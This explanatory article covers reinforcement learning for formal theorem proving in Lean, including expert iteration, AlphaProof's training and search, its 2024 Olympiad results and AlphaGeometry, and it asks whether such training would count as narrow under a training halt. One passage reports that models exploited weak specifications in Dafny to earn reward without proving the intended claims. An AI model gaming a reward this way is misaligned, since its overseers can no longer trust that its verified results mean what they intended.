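# Reinforcement Learning for Formal Theorem Proving: Does It Transfer to General Reasoning, and Would It Count as Narrow Under a Training Halt?

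## What is a formal proof, and how can a machine learn from one?

In reinforcement learning for formal theorem proving, an AI model learns to write mathematical proofs by trial and error, while a separate program checks each attempt. The proofs are formal, meaning that their language is exact enough for a program to check every step. Most current systems write them in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a program that helps people build proofs and verifies them). The subject matters outside mathematics because developers of general language models can borrow its training methods, and because anyone who wants to halt the training of powerful AI has to decide what to do about models that learn only mathematics.

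### A short proof in Lean

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the short history in Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis. To prove something in it, a user first writes a *statement*, which lists the assumptions and the claim. The claim becomes the *goal*. The user then enters *tactics*, commands that change what remains to prove, until no goal is left. At any moment the *proof state* consists of the open goals and the facts available for proving them. Tanimoto (2025), in *Introduzione alla formalizzazione della matematica in Lean*, a doctoral course in Rome, gives an example with three tactics, which looks like this with its assumptions reordered:

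```lean
example (p q r : Prop) (hqr : q → r) (hpq : p → q) (hp : p) : r := by
  apply hqr
  apply hpq
  exact hp
```

The letters `p`, `q` and `r` stand for any propositions. For example, `p` could be "n is divisible by 12", `q` "n is divisible by 6" and `r` "n is divisible by 3". The brackets contain three named assumptions. `hp` is a proof of `p`, `hpq` is a proof that `p` implies `q`, and `hqr` is a proof that `q` implies `r`. The claim, `r`, comes after the last single colon, and `by` marks the start of the tactics.

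| Tactic | Goal afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | r | This is the claim. |
| `apply hqr` | q | Since q implies r, a proof of q will do. |
| `apply hpq` | p | Since p implies q, a proof of p will do. |
| `exact hp` | none | `hp` is a proof of p. |

The proof works backwards from the claim to the three assumptions, which stay available throughout. Typing `exact hp` at the start would produce an error, because `hp` proves p and the goal at that point is r.

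Some tactics split a goal. In Lean's tutorial, `apply And.intro` turns the goal "p and (q and p)" into two goals, "p" and "q and p", and the user has to close both. Longer proofs therefore branch like a tree. Lean can also accept a tactic that leaves a goal that can't be proved. The tutorial applies `generalize` to the goal 2 + 3 = 5, which replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number x, and the new goal, 2 + x = 5, has no proof. Only `sorry` can close it, a placeholder that closes any goal and makes Lean print a warning. Mathematicians use `sorry` to mark gaps they intend to fill later.

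Most proofs build on earlier definitions and theorems, which Lean's users collect in a shared library called Mathlib. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, though software generated many of these. A model in training can apply Mathlib's lemmas and imitate its human-written proofs.

### What the checker guarantees

Tactics make proofs easier to write. Running them produces a *proof term*, a single expression that contains the whole argument. For Tanimoto's example, the term is `hqr (hpq hp)`. Combining `hpq` with `hp` gives a proof of q, and combining `hqr` with that proof gives a proof of r. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the term and does nothing else. As Lean's reference manual explains, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel will reject any bad term the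 tactic builds.

Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` only by using a special axiom that can prove anything, according to Lean's manual. The command `#print axioms` reveals its use by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. A finished proof should depend on none beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A training program can run the same check and refuse to reward incomplete proofs.

Checking is also fast. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of independent checkers, lists one that verified all of Mathlib in 63 seconds, though running the tactics that produce the terms takes longer. Another MIT thesis, Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), calls the feedback from such tools binary, automatic and deterministic. A training signal that a program computes without human judgement is a *verifiable reward*. The kernel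 gives no credit for a fluent argument with a gap in the middle, whereas a tired human grader or a second language model may.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement says what its author meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can easily define a complicated statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it. Getting the statement right can be hard even for experts. Tan recounts that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent theorem of Peter Scholze, a team of mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem. The kernel also cannot check whether a result is worth having. As the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean will certify results nobody cares about, such as 17 plus 18 equals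 35.

The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning matters for machine learning because training strengthens whatever earns reward. If a statement is accidentally trivial, a model will learn to prove the trivial version. Tan found models exploiting weak specifications this way in Dafny, a different verification language. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends building the proof in an isolated environment and comparing the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. So it is hard to earn reward with an invalid proof, but the quality of the reward still depends on the statements that people or programs supply.

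### Proof search as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a model acts, a program scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Poesia, in *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Formal Mathematics*, a Harvard lecture, sets theorem proving beside chess and Go as a game that fits this scheme. The standard terms carry over directly:

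- The *state* s is the proof state.
- An *action* a is a tactic. Lean responds with a new state or an error.
- The *reward* is typically 1 for a complete proof that the checker accepts and 0 for anything else.
- The *policy*, π(a | s), is the probability that the model chooses tactic a in state s.
- The *value*, V(s), is the reward that the policy can expect from state s onwards. With a reward of 1 or 0, this is the probability of finishing the proof from there.

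Suppose a model attempting Tanimoto's proof picks the right tactic with probability 0.8 in the first state, 0.5 in the second and 0.9 in the third, and any wrong choice ends the attempt. The third state then has value 0.9, the second 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the first 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. Training on the successful attempts raises the three probabilities and therefore the values. The goal 2 + x = 5 has value 0 under every policy. A *tree search* explores many possible sequences of tactics, and value estimates help it abandon dead ends like this one early.

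*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) identifies two differences between theorem proving and board games as the main obstacles. The first is that a Go player chooses from a finite list of moves, whereas a tactic may need an expression that appears nowhere in the goal. One problem in OpenAI's announcement of the same work asks for a proof that ((n+2)! − (n+1)!)/n! is a perfect square. The model's first tactic, `use n + 1`, supplied the number to be squared, and the remaining tactics only verified the algebra. A language model can supply such an expression because it generates text instead of choosing from a list of moves prepared in advance.

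The other difficulty is the lack of an opponent. A Go program that plays against itself always faces a player of its own strength, so the challenge grows as the program improves. The difficulty of a theorem doesn't adjust to the model. If a statement is far too hard, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing.

### GPT-f and expert iteration

OpenAI's early systems dealt with these obstacles in turn. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a language model with up to 774 million parameters that proved theorems in Metamath, an older formal language whose only rule is substitution. The model read a goal and proposed 32 tactics. The checker discarded the invalid ones, and the search added the subgoals from the rest to a tree. The search then expanded the open goal that the model had reached with the greatest confidence,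 and repeated this for up to 128 expansions in the standard evaluation. The best version proved 56.22% of about a thousand theorems kept out of training, compared with 21.16% for the previous best system. The Metamath community also adopted some of its shorter proofs into the main library.

Two years later Polu and colleagues moved to Lean and addressed the problem that theorem proving has no opponent to train against. Their method, *expert iteration*, repeatedly searches for proofs and retrains the model on those it finds. They first trained a model on human proofs from Mathlib, then used its own initial searches to teach it to estimate how many steps a goal still needed. This estimate served as the value that guided the search. In each round the current model attempted every statement in a large pool. The researchers added the successful proofs to the training data, retrained from the same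 starting model, and used the result in the next round. By the end the model's own output made up more than 90% of the data.

In place of an opponent, the model had a pool of statements of graded difficulty, given without proofs. It could learn from the easy ones immediately, and each round let it prove slightly harder ones. The researchers tested the idea on 5,600 computer-generated inequalities. On the 800 most deeply nested ones, repeated search without retraining proved none, while expert iteration proved six. That is only a few, but the model had seen no human proof at that level of difficulty.

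A full training run required about as much computation as a single A100, then a leading AI chip, could do in 2,000 days, and the trained model could rarely chain together more than two or three non-trivial steps. Later systems kept the basic method but scaled up almost everything else. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe one of these systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

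### What the benchmarks measure

The usual benchmark in 2022 was miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems stated in formal language, half for validation (checking progress during development) and half for the final test. Its problems come from school contests such as the American AMC and AIME, with some from the International Mathematical Olympiad. PutnamBench is harder. It is named after the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, and Tan describes its contents as competition and graduate-level mathematics. In May 2026 he cited a score of nearly 88% on it by a system called Seed-Prover 1.5. People have already written the formal statements in both benchmarks, so a score measures the ability to prove a given statement but not the ability to formulate one.

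Researchers usually report scores as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of success, then the chance that at least one of them works is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 8, this comes to about 57%. Real scores climb more slowly because some problems have a p close to zero, and repeated attempts hardly help with those. Polu and colleagues' final model scored 33.6% on the validation half of miniF2F with one attempt, 41.2% with eight and 47.3% with 64. Counting the best of many attempts would overstate the ability of a system that answers in ordinary language, since somebody would still have to pick out the right answer, but in formal proving the checker does this automatically.

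The meaning of an "attempt" varies between systems, however. Polu and colleagues counted a whole tree search as one attempt, with up to 512 expansions and eight proposed tactics at each, or up to 4,096 proposals. For other systems, an attempt is one complete proof written in a single pass. Tan mentions a prover that generated up to 25,600 such proofs for its hardest problems. Two pass@8 figures from different designs may therefore reflect very different amounts of computation.

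The best-known result from 2022 is OpenAI's announced improvement on miniF2F from 29.3% to 41.2%. Both figures are pass@8 scores on the validation half, but the lower one comes from an earlier model with a smaller search budget. OpenAI's own model scored 35.5% before expert iteration began, so expert iteration accounts for roughly half of the gain. On the test half, the corresponding rise was from 31.1% to 34.5%, so expert iteration improved performance on competition problems in 2022, but only modestly.

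### Two kinds of transfer

Training on formal proofs could transfer to general reasoning in two ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *Method transfer* happens when developers reuse a training or search method from theorem proving to build other models, even if the prover itself is good only at proofs. *Skill transfer* happens when a trained model improves at tasks outside the domain of its training, for example if a model trained only on proofs gets better at planning or legal analysis.

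Polu and Sutskever justified their research by arguing that proving theorems very likely takes general and flexible reasoning, so that progress in one would be progress in the other. Their research did not establish this. The 2022 experiments by Polu and colleagues give a small reason for caution, even within mathematics. When they trained their model on its first searches for proofs of Mathlib theorems, its single-attempt score on other Mathlib theorems rose from 46.7% to 56.3%, while its score on miniF2F, a set of contest problems, moved only from 28.4% to 28.5%. Further rounds on Mathlib alone eventually raised the miniF2F score to 31.3%, so the skill did transfer from library theorems to contest problems, but slowly, even though both were in Lean.

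The other question, a political one, is whether a training run that uses only mathematics would count as narrow under a halt agreement, meaning a proposed or actual agreement to stop training AI systems above a stated limit. If the agreement exempts narrow systems, whether a large mathematics run may go ahead while others stop depends on how it is classified. Strong skill transfer would make the resulting model more general than its subject suggests. With strong method transfer, the run would yield techniques for building general models even if its own model remains limited to mathematics.

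## How does AlphaProof learn to prove theorems?

AlphaProof keeps the cycle of expert iteration, in which it searches for proofs, checks them in Lean and trains on the ones that pass. Its search method comes from AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero could start each game from the same position, but a prover needs a new theorem each time. Hubert and colleagues therefore used more than half of their reported computation to produce statements for AlphaProof to practise on.

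The table lists the stages in order. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for one day.

| Stage | Material | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | outside the budget |
| Fine-tuning | about 300,000 state-tactic pairs from Mathlib | about 10 TPU-days |
| Autoformalization | about 1 million problems, turned into about 80 million Lean statements | about 100,000 TPU-days |
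| Main reinforcement learning | attempts to prove or disprove those statements | about 80,000 TPU-days |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | hundreds of thousands of variants of each hard problem | up to 500 TPU-days per problem on average |

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The network first trained on public code and mathematical text, split into tokens (word fragments), by learning to predict missing tokens and the ones that come next. It went over this material about 50 times, so an estimate of compute based on the dataset's size alone would be too low by a factor of about fifty. The encoder, the half of the network that reads, processed about 12 trillion tokens, and the decoder, the half that writes, processed about 3 trillion.

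Hubert and colleagues kept all Lean code out of the pretraining data so the network could not memorize formal proofs of the benchmark problems. They concede that the data may have included solutions in ordinary language to some old competition problems.

Lean therefore entered the training only in the next stage, when the network was fine-tuned on human proofs from Mathlib. Each training example paired a proof state with the tactic the human author used there. In Tanimoto's three-line proof, for example, the goal r and its assumptions would be paired with `apply hqr`. The tactics came to only about 5 million tokens. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists 500 training steps of 4,096 pairs each, or about seven passes through the data. The network also learned from the structure of these proofs to estimate how many more steps a goal needed.

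### Eighty million statements

At this point AlphaProof could imitate Mathlib's authors but had few problems to practise on, because people have formalized only a tiny fraction of the problems written in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general language model at the time, to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language, a process called *autoformalization*.

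Experts first translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, ranging from pre-algebra to Olympiad level, and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini generated more explanations modelled on these, which gave roughly 7,000 examples for fine-tuning the translator. The researchers then trained the translator further on problems that already had a correct Lean statement. A low-powered version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one. When it succeeded, the researchers added the translation to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

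The translator was still far from reliable. Its top candidate was correct for 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems (81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics) and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. To compensate, the researchers generated several translations of each problem and translated the whole collection again whenever the translator improved. If a problem asked for an answer ("find all n such that..."), they supplied a plausible one, because a theorem in Lean has to be a definite claim. This process turned 1 million problems into 80 million statements.

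A mistranslated statement is still useful for training because AlphaProof does not need to prove the problem that the author had in mind. For example, if the translator drops "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd", the resulting statement is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it with the counterexample 2. Lean checks the disproof as strictly as it would check a proof, and the network learns something about finding counterexamples. In a competition, the same mistake would invalidate the entry, because the task is to prove a particular theorem. In training, the main harm from bad translations is wasted effort on trivial statements, which AlphaProof limits with a separate mechanism.

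AlphaProof's dependence on Gemini affects whether it counts as a narrow system. The prover trains on mathematics and code, but its problems came from Gemini, a general language model that could already read mathematics in English.

### Why the return is minus 6

AlphaProof receives a reward of r = −1 for every tactic, instead of a single reward of 1 for a finished proof. The *return* G from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a goal that takes four more tactics has a return of −4, and a shorter proof has a higher return than a longer one.

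When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, AlphaProof takes the lowest return among them and ignores the others:

G = −1 + min(G₁, G₂, …)

AlphaProof in effect measures the length of a proof's longest branch. If a tactic splits a goal into two branches that need 3 and 5 more tactics, the branches have returns of −3 and −5. The return for the whole proof is −6, which comes from taking the lower of the two and subtracting 1 for the tactic that made the split. Counting every tactic would have given −9.

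Hubert and colleagues call the sum of the branches' returns the more natural choice, but they preferred the minimum because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. For example, two tactics that each leave eight steps of work would both have a return of −9 under the sum. Under the minimum, a tactic that splits those steps into branches of 4 and 4 has a return of −5, while one that splits them into 1 and 7 has a return of −8.

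The reward counts tactics and takes no notice of how long or obscure each one is. Hubert and colleagues print a striking example, AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The problem gives four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

The first tactic brings in a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which implies that aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities, and gives it facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. Lean does the remaining algebra. The proof of this Olympiad problem takes two tactics, though a student would need much longer to write out the steps that `nlinarith` automates.

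### The network and its search tree

The proof network has 3 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest GPT-f. It reads the proof state as text and has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy proposes six tactics at a time, and the value estimates the return, meaning how many steps the longest branch still needs. The network does nothing else in AlphaProof, so nobody can ask it a question in English and get an answer in English.

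The tree search combines two kinds of choice. At an ordinary state, any one of the proposed tactics will do if it leads to a proof, so the alternatives form an OR. Where a tactic has split the goal, the prover must finish every subgoal, so they form an AND. The search builds an AND-OR tree of such nodes by repeating a cycle that the researchers call a simulation:

1. Starting from the original statement, it follows the most promising choices until it reaches a state that it has not yet expanded.
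2. It samples six tactics there and runs them in Lean, which rejects the invalid ones. If two tactics lead to the same state, the search keeps one.
3. The network estimates the value of the new state, and the search passes the estimate back up the path. At an AND node it passes on the lowest value among the subgoals, in line with the definition of the return.

"Most promising" has a precise meaning. In state s, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

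Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried tactic a in state s, and the sum runs over all the tactics b available in that state. Q is high when few steps seem to remain. With the published settings, it is 1 for a goal one step from completion and about 0.75 for a goal thirty steps away. The second term favours tactics that the search has tried less often, and c(s) sets its weight. π is the policy's probability, but the setting τ = 200 flattens it almost completely. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.997, and one of 0.001 becomes 0.966. The policy therefore affects the search mainly through which tactics it proposes, and has almost no effect on the order in which the search tries them.

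At an AND node, the formula uses 1 − Q in place of Q, which directs the search to the subgoal that looks hardest. This makes sense because work on the easy subgoals is wasted if the hard one has no proof.

The six tactics may not include the right one, because the policy may rate a crucial step as unlikely. With *progressive sampling*, the search draws another six once it has visited a state often enough. It does this when n ≤ C · N^α, where n is the number of batches drawn so far and N is the number of visits. With C = 0.01 and α = 0.6, a state gets its second batch after about 2,150 visits and its third after about 6,800. The great majority of states never get a second batch, so the extra tactics go to the few states that most of the search passes through.

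AlphaProof can keep one search tree for the whole attempt and return to an abandoned branch at any time, because it has no opponent and doesn't have to commit to moves as AlphaZero did. When it finds a proof, a separate run of the ordinary Lean program checks it from the beginning and confirms that it uses only the three standard axioms. The researchers also put a time limit on every tactic and capped the size of whole numbers, since a program that tries millions of tactics will eventually start a calculation that would take impractically long to finish.

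### The main training loop

Three kinds of program run the main loop. A *matchmaker* hands out problems, many *actors* search for proofs in parallel, and a *learner* updates the network.

The matchmaker selects which statements the actors attempt. It gives full weight to a statement that is new, that it has assigned fewer than eight times, or that the actors have solved in some recent attempts and missed in others. If a statement remains unsolved after eight attempts, its weight drops to a tenth. Twelve successful proofs in a row reduce the weight to a thousandth, and a disproof removes the statement. The budget for an attempt starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to a maximum of 16,000. Polu and colleagues had supplied statements of graded difficulty, whereas AlphaProof grades statements from its own record of success and revises the grades as the network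 improves.

Half of the tasks ask the actor to disprove the statement. These tasks are wasted when the statement is true, but they are needed because no human has checked the 80 million translations, so nobody knows in advance which ones are true.

Each update of the network draws 90% of its examples from proofs and disproofs that the actors have found and 10% from the human proofs in Mathlib. It uses no failed attempts. As in fine-tuning, the policy learns to predict the tactics in successful proofs, but most of these proofs are now its own. The reward of −1 per tactic affects the policy indirectly. The value function learns to predict returns and steers the search towards short proofs, which the policy then learns to imitate. Although AlphaProof descends from AlphaZero, its learning rule is therefore close to the expert iteration of 2022. The main differences are the number of statements,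 the use of disproofs, the search, and an update that runs continuously instead of in separate rounds.

The loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved nearly all of its training statements. It also solved more benchmark problems from outside the training data, and needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of historical IMO problems with 300 simulations per problem, while early versions could not reach that rate even with far more simulations.

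### Training again for a single problem

If a long search fails to solve a hard problem, AlphaProof can train further on variants of that problem, a method called *test-time reinforcement learning*. It copies the trained network, generates the variants, and trains the copy on them using the same loop of matchmaker, actors and learner.

Gemini writes most of the variants. Its prompt contains examples from a collection of 791 pairs of problems and variants, which illustrate common problem-solving strategies such as simplifying the problem, generalizing it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. Another program makes small systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. Lean discards variants with faulty syntax. The most promising variants, such as those whose text is closest to the target, become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands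 of different statements for each target.

Problem 6 of the 2024 Olympiad illustrates what such a family of variants might look like. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers where at least one of two equations holds for each pair x and y. An easy variant might ask only for a proof that f(0) = 0, while a harder one might assume that the first equation always holds. Each proof AlphaProof finds adjusts the network slightly towards tactics that work on this kind of function, and it may eventually prove the original problem. Once it has, the matchmaker stops assigning the problem and its variants.

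Soon after the announcement, Jason Rute guessed why this training might beat a longer search. Independent attempts share no information, and paths in a tree search share little beyond their common beginning, so a trick that works in one branch has to be found again in the next (Rute, 2024, *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*). Training stores the trick in the network, where every later attempt can use it.

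### Benchmark results

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three collections: a corrected version of miniF2F, 189 Putnam problems kept out of training (PutnamBench-test), and formal-imo, a new set of 258 non-geometry IMO problems. The compute budgets are averages per problem and don't include the main training.

| System | Computation per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
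|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | not stated | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model, was the strongest earlier system in the comparison. Its miniF2F score comes from a different version of the problems, but its gap with AlphaProof on the Putnam set is too wide for such differences to explain. Other systems, such as Seed-Prover 1.5, caught up soon after these 2025 results.

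Test-time reinforcement learning with 500 TPU-days of computation scored about 15 percentage points higher on both formal-imo and PutnamBench-test than search with 12 TPU-hours. Some of this gain may come from the thousandfold increase in computation rather than from learning. Extending search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a 360-fold increase, had already added 10.5 and 11.5 points on the two benchmarks. That is a little over 4 points for every tenfold increase in computation, compared with roughly 5 for the step to test-time reinforcement learning. If search had kept improving at its earlier rate, it would have made up most of the 15-point difference. It might well have levelled off instead, since the problems still unsolved after 12 TPU-hours are the ones that search handles badly, but a comparison at unequal budgets can't show whether it would have.

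The gains also varied by subject. In the supplement, Hubert and colleagues report that the score on Putnam linear algebra rose from 16.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search to 38.9% with the full test-time training, while the score on Putnam geometry fell from 39.5% to 35.0%. Each group has only about 20 problems, so one or two problems can account for the drop in geometry. AlphaProof remained weakest in combinatorics, where its best result on formal-imo was 20.3%, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

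### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO sets six problems, each worth seven points. DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organizers released the 2024 problems. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems (1 and 6) and one number theory problem (2). A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem (4). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems (3 and 5).

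Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave full marks to all four solutions. The total was 28 out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range, and AlphaProof earned 21 of those 28 points. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), gold began at 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it. Only five contestants solved Problem 6.

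Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each of the three problems it solved, using many chips in parallel. The comparison with a silver medallist therefore applies only to the score. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, said that the contestants would have solved far more problems if they had been given three days.

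Lean experts also did part of the work by translating the five non-geometry problems by hand. DeepMind had consulted the judges, who cared more about whether the system could solve a formal statement than whether it could read English. Problem 5 asks for the best strategy for a snail crossing a grid with hidden monsters, and the experts failed to formalize it on the first day. In a side experiment, though, the automatic translator produced correct versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof would probably have solved the same problems without the experts' translations.

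Problem 6 asks for the smallest possible value of a number c, and AlphaProof received it with the answer left blank, as Wieser (2024) confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users. The Lean theorem that DeepMind published contains the answer, 2, because it shows the statement after the answer was filled in. *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International...*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an objection, based on the published theorem, that the model had less to do than a contestant. For each problem of this kind, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones with up to ten minutes of search each.

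This filter removed 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, probably because refuting a value of c that is too large requires proving that some smaller value suffices, which is nearly as hard as solving the whole problem. The correct answer was among Gemini's candidates every time, including for Problem 5, which AlphaProof failed to prove. The system therefore found its own answers, but it relied on a general language model to propose them.

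### What the proofs look like

Lean accepted the three proofs, but human readers found them odd. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in the discussion that Wieser opened, noticed that the solution to Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, proves everything of substance in the base case, and leaves only a trivial induction step. Another participant asked whether the training ought to reward shorter proofs. According to the later *Nature* paper, it already did, but a penalty of 1 for a pointless tactic makes little difference when the search stops at the first complete proof it finds.

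Opinions differed on how much insight the proofs contain. Gowers told DeepMind he was very impressed that a program could come up with one of the non-obvious constructions. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay on the mathematics blog Lemmata, gives a less favorable assessment. The key to Problem 2 is to work with remainders on division by ab + 1. AlphaProof found this idea, but o4-mini-high, a small general reasoning model from OpenAI, could also solve the problem informally when given the idea as a hint. On Problem 6, AlphaProof worked through a very long list of cases, whereas a human solver would establish general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. The essay suggests that the two problems AlphaProof missed required more creativity than the ones it solved.

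Four hard problems are too few to support that conclusion by themselves, but the low score on 77 combinatorics problems in formal-imo also supports it. The cause could instead be a lack of good training data, and the published results don't separate that from a lack of creativity. The automatic translator got only a third of its combinatorics problems right, so AlphaProof probably trained on fewer correctly translated problems in that field than in any other. Games and strategies are also awkward to express in Lean, as the snail problem shows.

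### Stated limits

Hubert and colleagues name computation as the first obstacle. Most academic groups could not afford the training, and spending days on one problem is too slow for ordinary use. Geometry was also an obstacle, because Mathlib lacked so many of the necessary notions that the researchers could not state many Olympiad geometry problems in Lean.

Their larger reservation is that AlphaProof has succeeded mostly on competition problems at the level of advanced school and undergraduate courses, which draw on a fixed library of concepts. Research also requires inventing concepts and judging which ones are interesting, and AlphaProof's reward encourages neither. Buzzard objected similarly in 2024 that a small, well-known list of techniques is enough for any IMO problem, while the interesting conjectures in his own field could not yet even be stated in Lean. Kim Morrison, another mathematician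 in the same discussion, thought that useful applications were closer. Researchers often want to know whether a minor lemma is true before building on it, and a machine that sometimes replied with a verified proof would help even if nobody could follow the argument.

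## How does AlphaGeometry work, and how much of it is reinforcement learning?

Neither AlphaGeometry nor AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad, uses reinforcement learning. Both learned by imitating proofs that a program had generated from random diagrams, and they search for new proofs without learning from the results. Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry 2 together with AlphaProof, but described only AlphaProof as based on reinforcement learning. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training a language model for Olympiad problems, also groups AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 under "neuro-symbolic and formal methods", a label that fits how they check proofs but doesn't specify how they learn.

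### An engine that deduces and a model that adds points

Lean was poorly suited to Olympiad geometry, so the original system uses a small language of its own, with statements for facts such as "these three points lie on one line" or "these two angles are equal". *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this language can express 75% of the non-combinatorial geometry problems set at the IMO since 2000. It can't express geometric inequalities, for example.

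A *symbolic engine* derives everything it can from the given facts. One part applies fixed if-then rules of geometry. The other treats angles, ratios and distances as quantities in linear equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations. For example, it deduces that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The two parts alternate until neither derives anything new, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

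The engine can only deduce facts about points already in the diagram, but many proofs need an extra point, called an *auxiliary construction*. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and a language model proposes which to add. OpenAI's early Lean prover similarly supplied the expression n + 1, which did not appear in its goal.

A school theorem shows how the two work together. In a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the angles at B and C are equal. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, write the assumptions as `triangle a b c; a b = a c` and the goal as `eqangle b a b c c b c a`. The goal means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. The proof then takes three steps:

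1. The engine starts from AB = AC, runs out of deductions and stops without a proof.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with two new facts: BD = DC, and D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, because they share AD. They are therefore congruent, and their angles at B and C are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

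If the new point doesn't help, the model proposes another, for up to 16 rounds. A *beam search* keeps the 512 highest-scoring sequences of constructions in each round, so one bad suggestion doesn't ruin the attempt.

### A hundred million synthetic proofs

Trinh and colleagues needed many examples of useful auxiliary constructions to train the model, but few human proofs existed in a suitable language, so they generated their own examples. They randomly sampled nearly a billion sets of assumptions and used the engine to derive the consequences of each. For each consequence, a *traceback* then worked backwards through the deductions to find the smallest set of assumptions that the proof needed.

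The traceback also shows which points are auxiliary. Suppose the program draws a triangle ABC with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC, and the engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal. The proof uses D, but the statement mentions only A, B and C, so the program moves D from the assumptions into the proof. In the resulting training example, the assumption is that AB = AC, the conclusion is that the angles at B and C are equal, and the proof begins by adding the midpoint D. To remove unnecessary constructions, the program also tries deleting auxiliary points and checks whether the engine can still reach the conclusion.

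Running this for 72 hours on 100,000 processors produced 100 million theorems with proofs, after duplicates were removed. The longest proof had 247 steps, and about 9 million proofs contained an auxiliary construction. None of the test problems appeared among the 100 million theorems.

The language model had 151 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the largest GPT-f, and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. It started from random weights, trained on all 100 million proofs, and then trained further on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. The system solved 25 of 30 test problems, or 21 without the first stage of training. The engine handles the ordinary deductions, but learning what it can deduce from new points apparently helps the model choose better ones.

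### Where reinforcement learning could have entered

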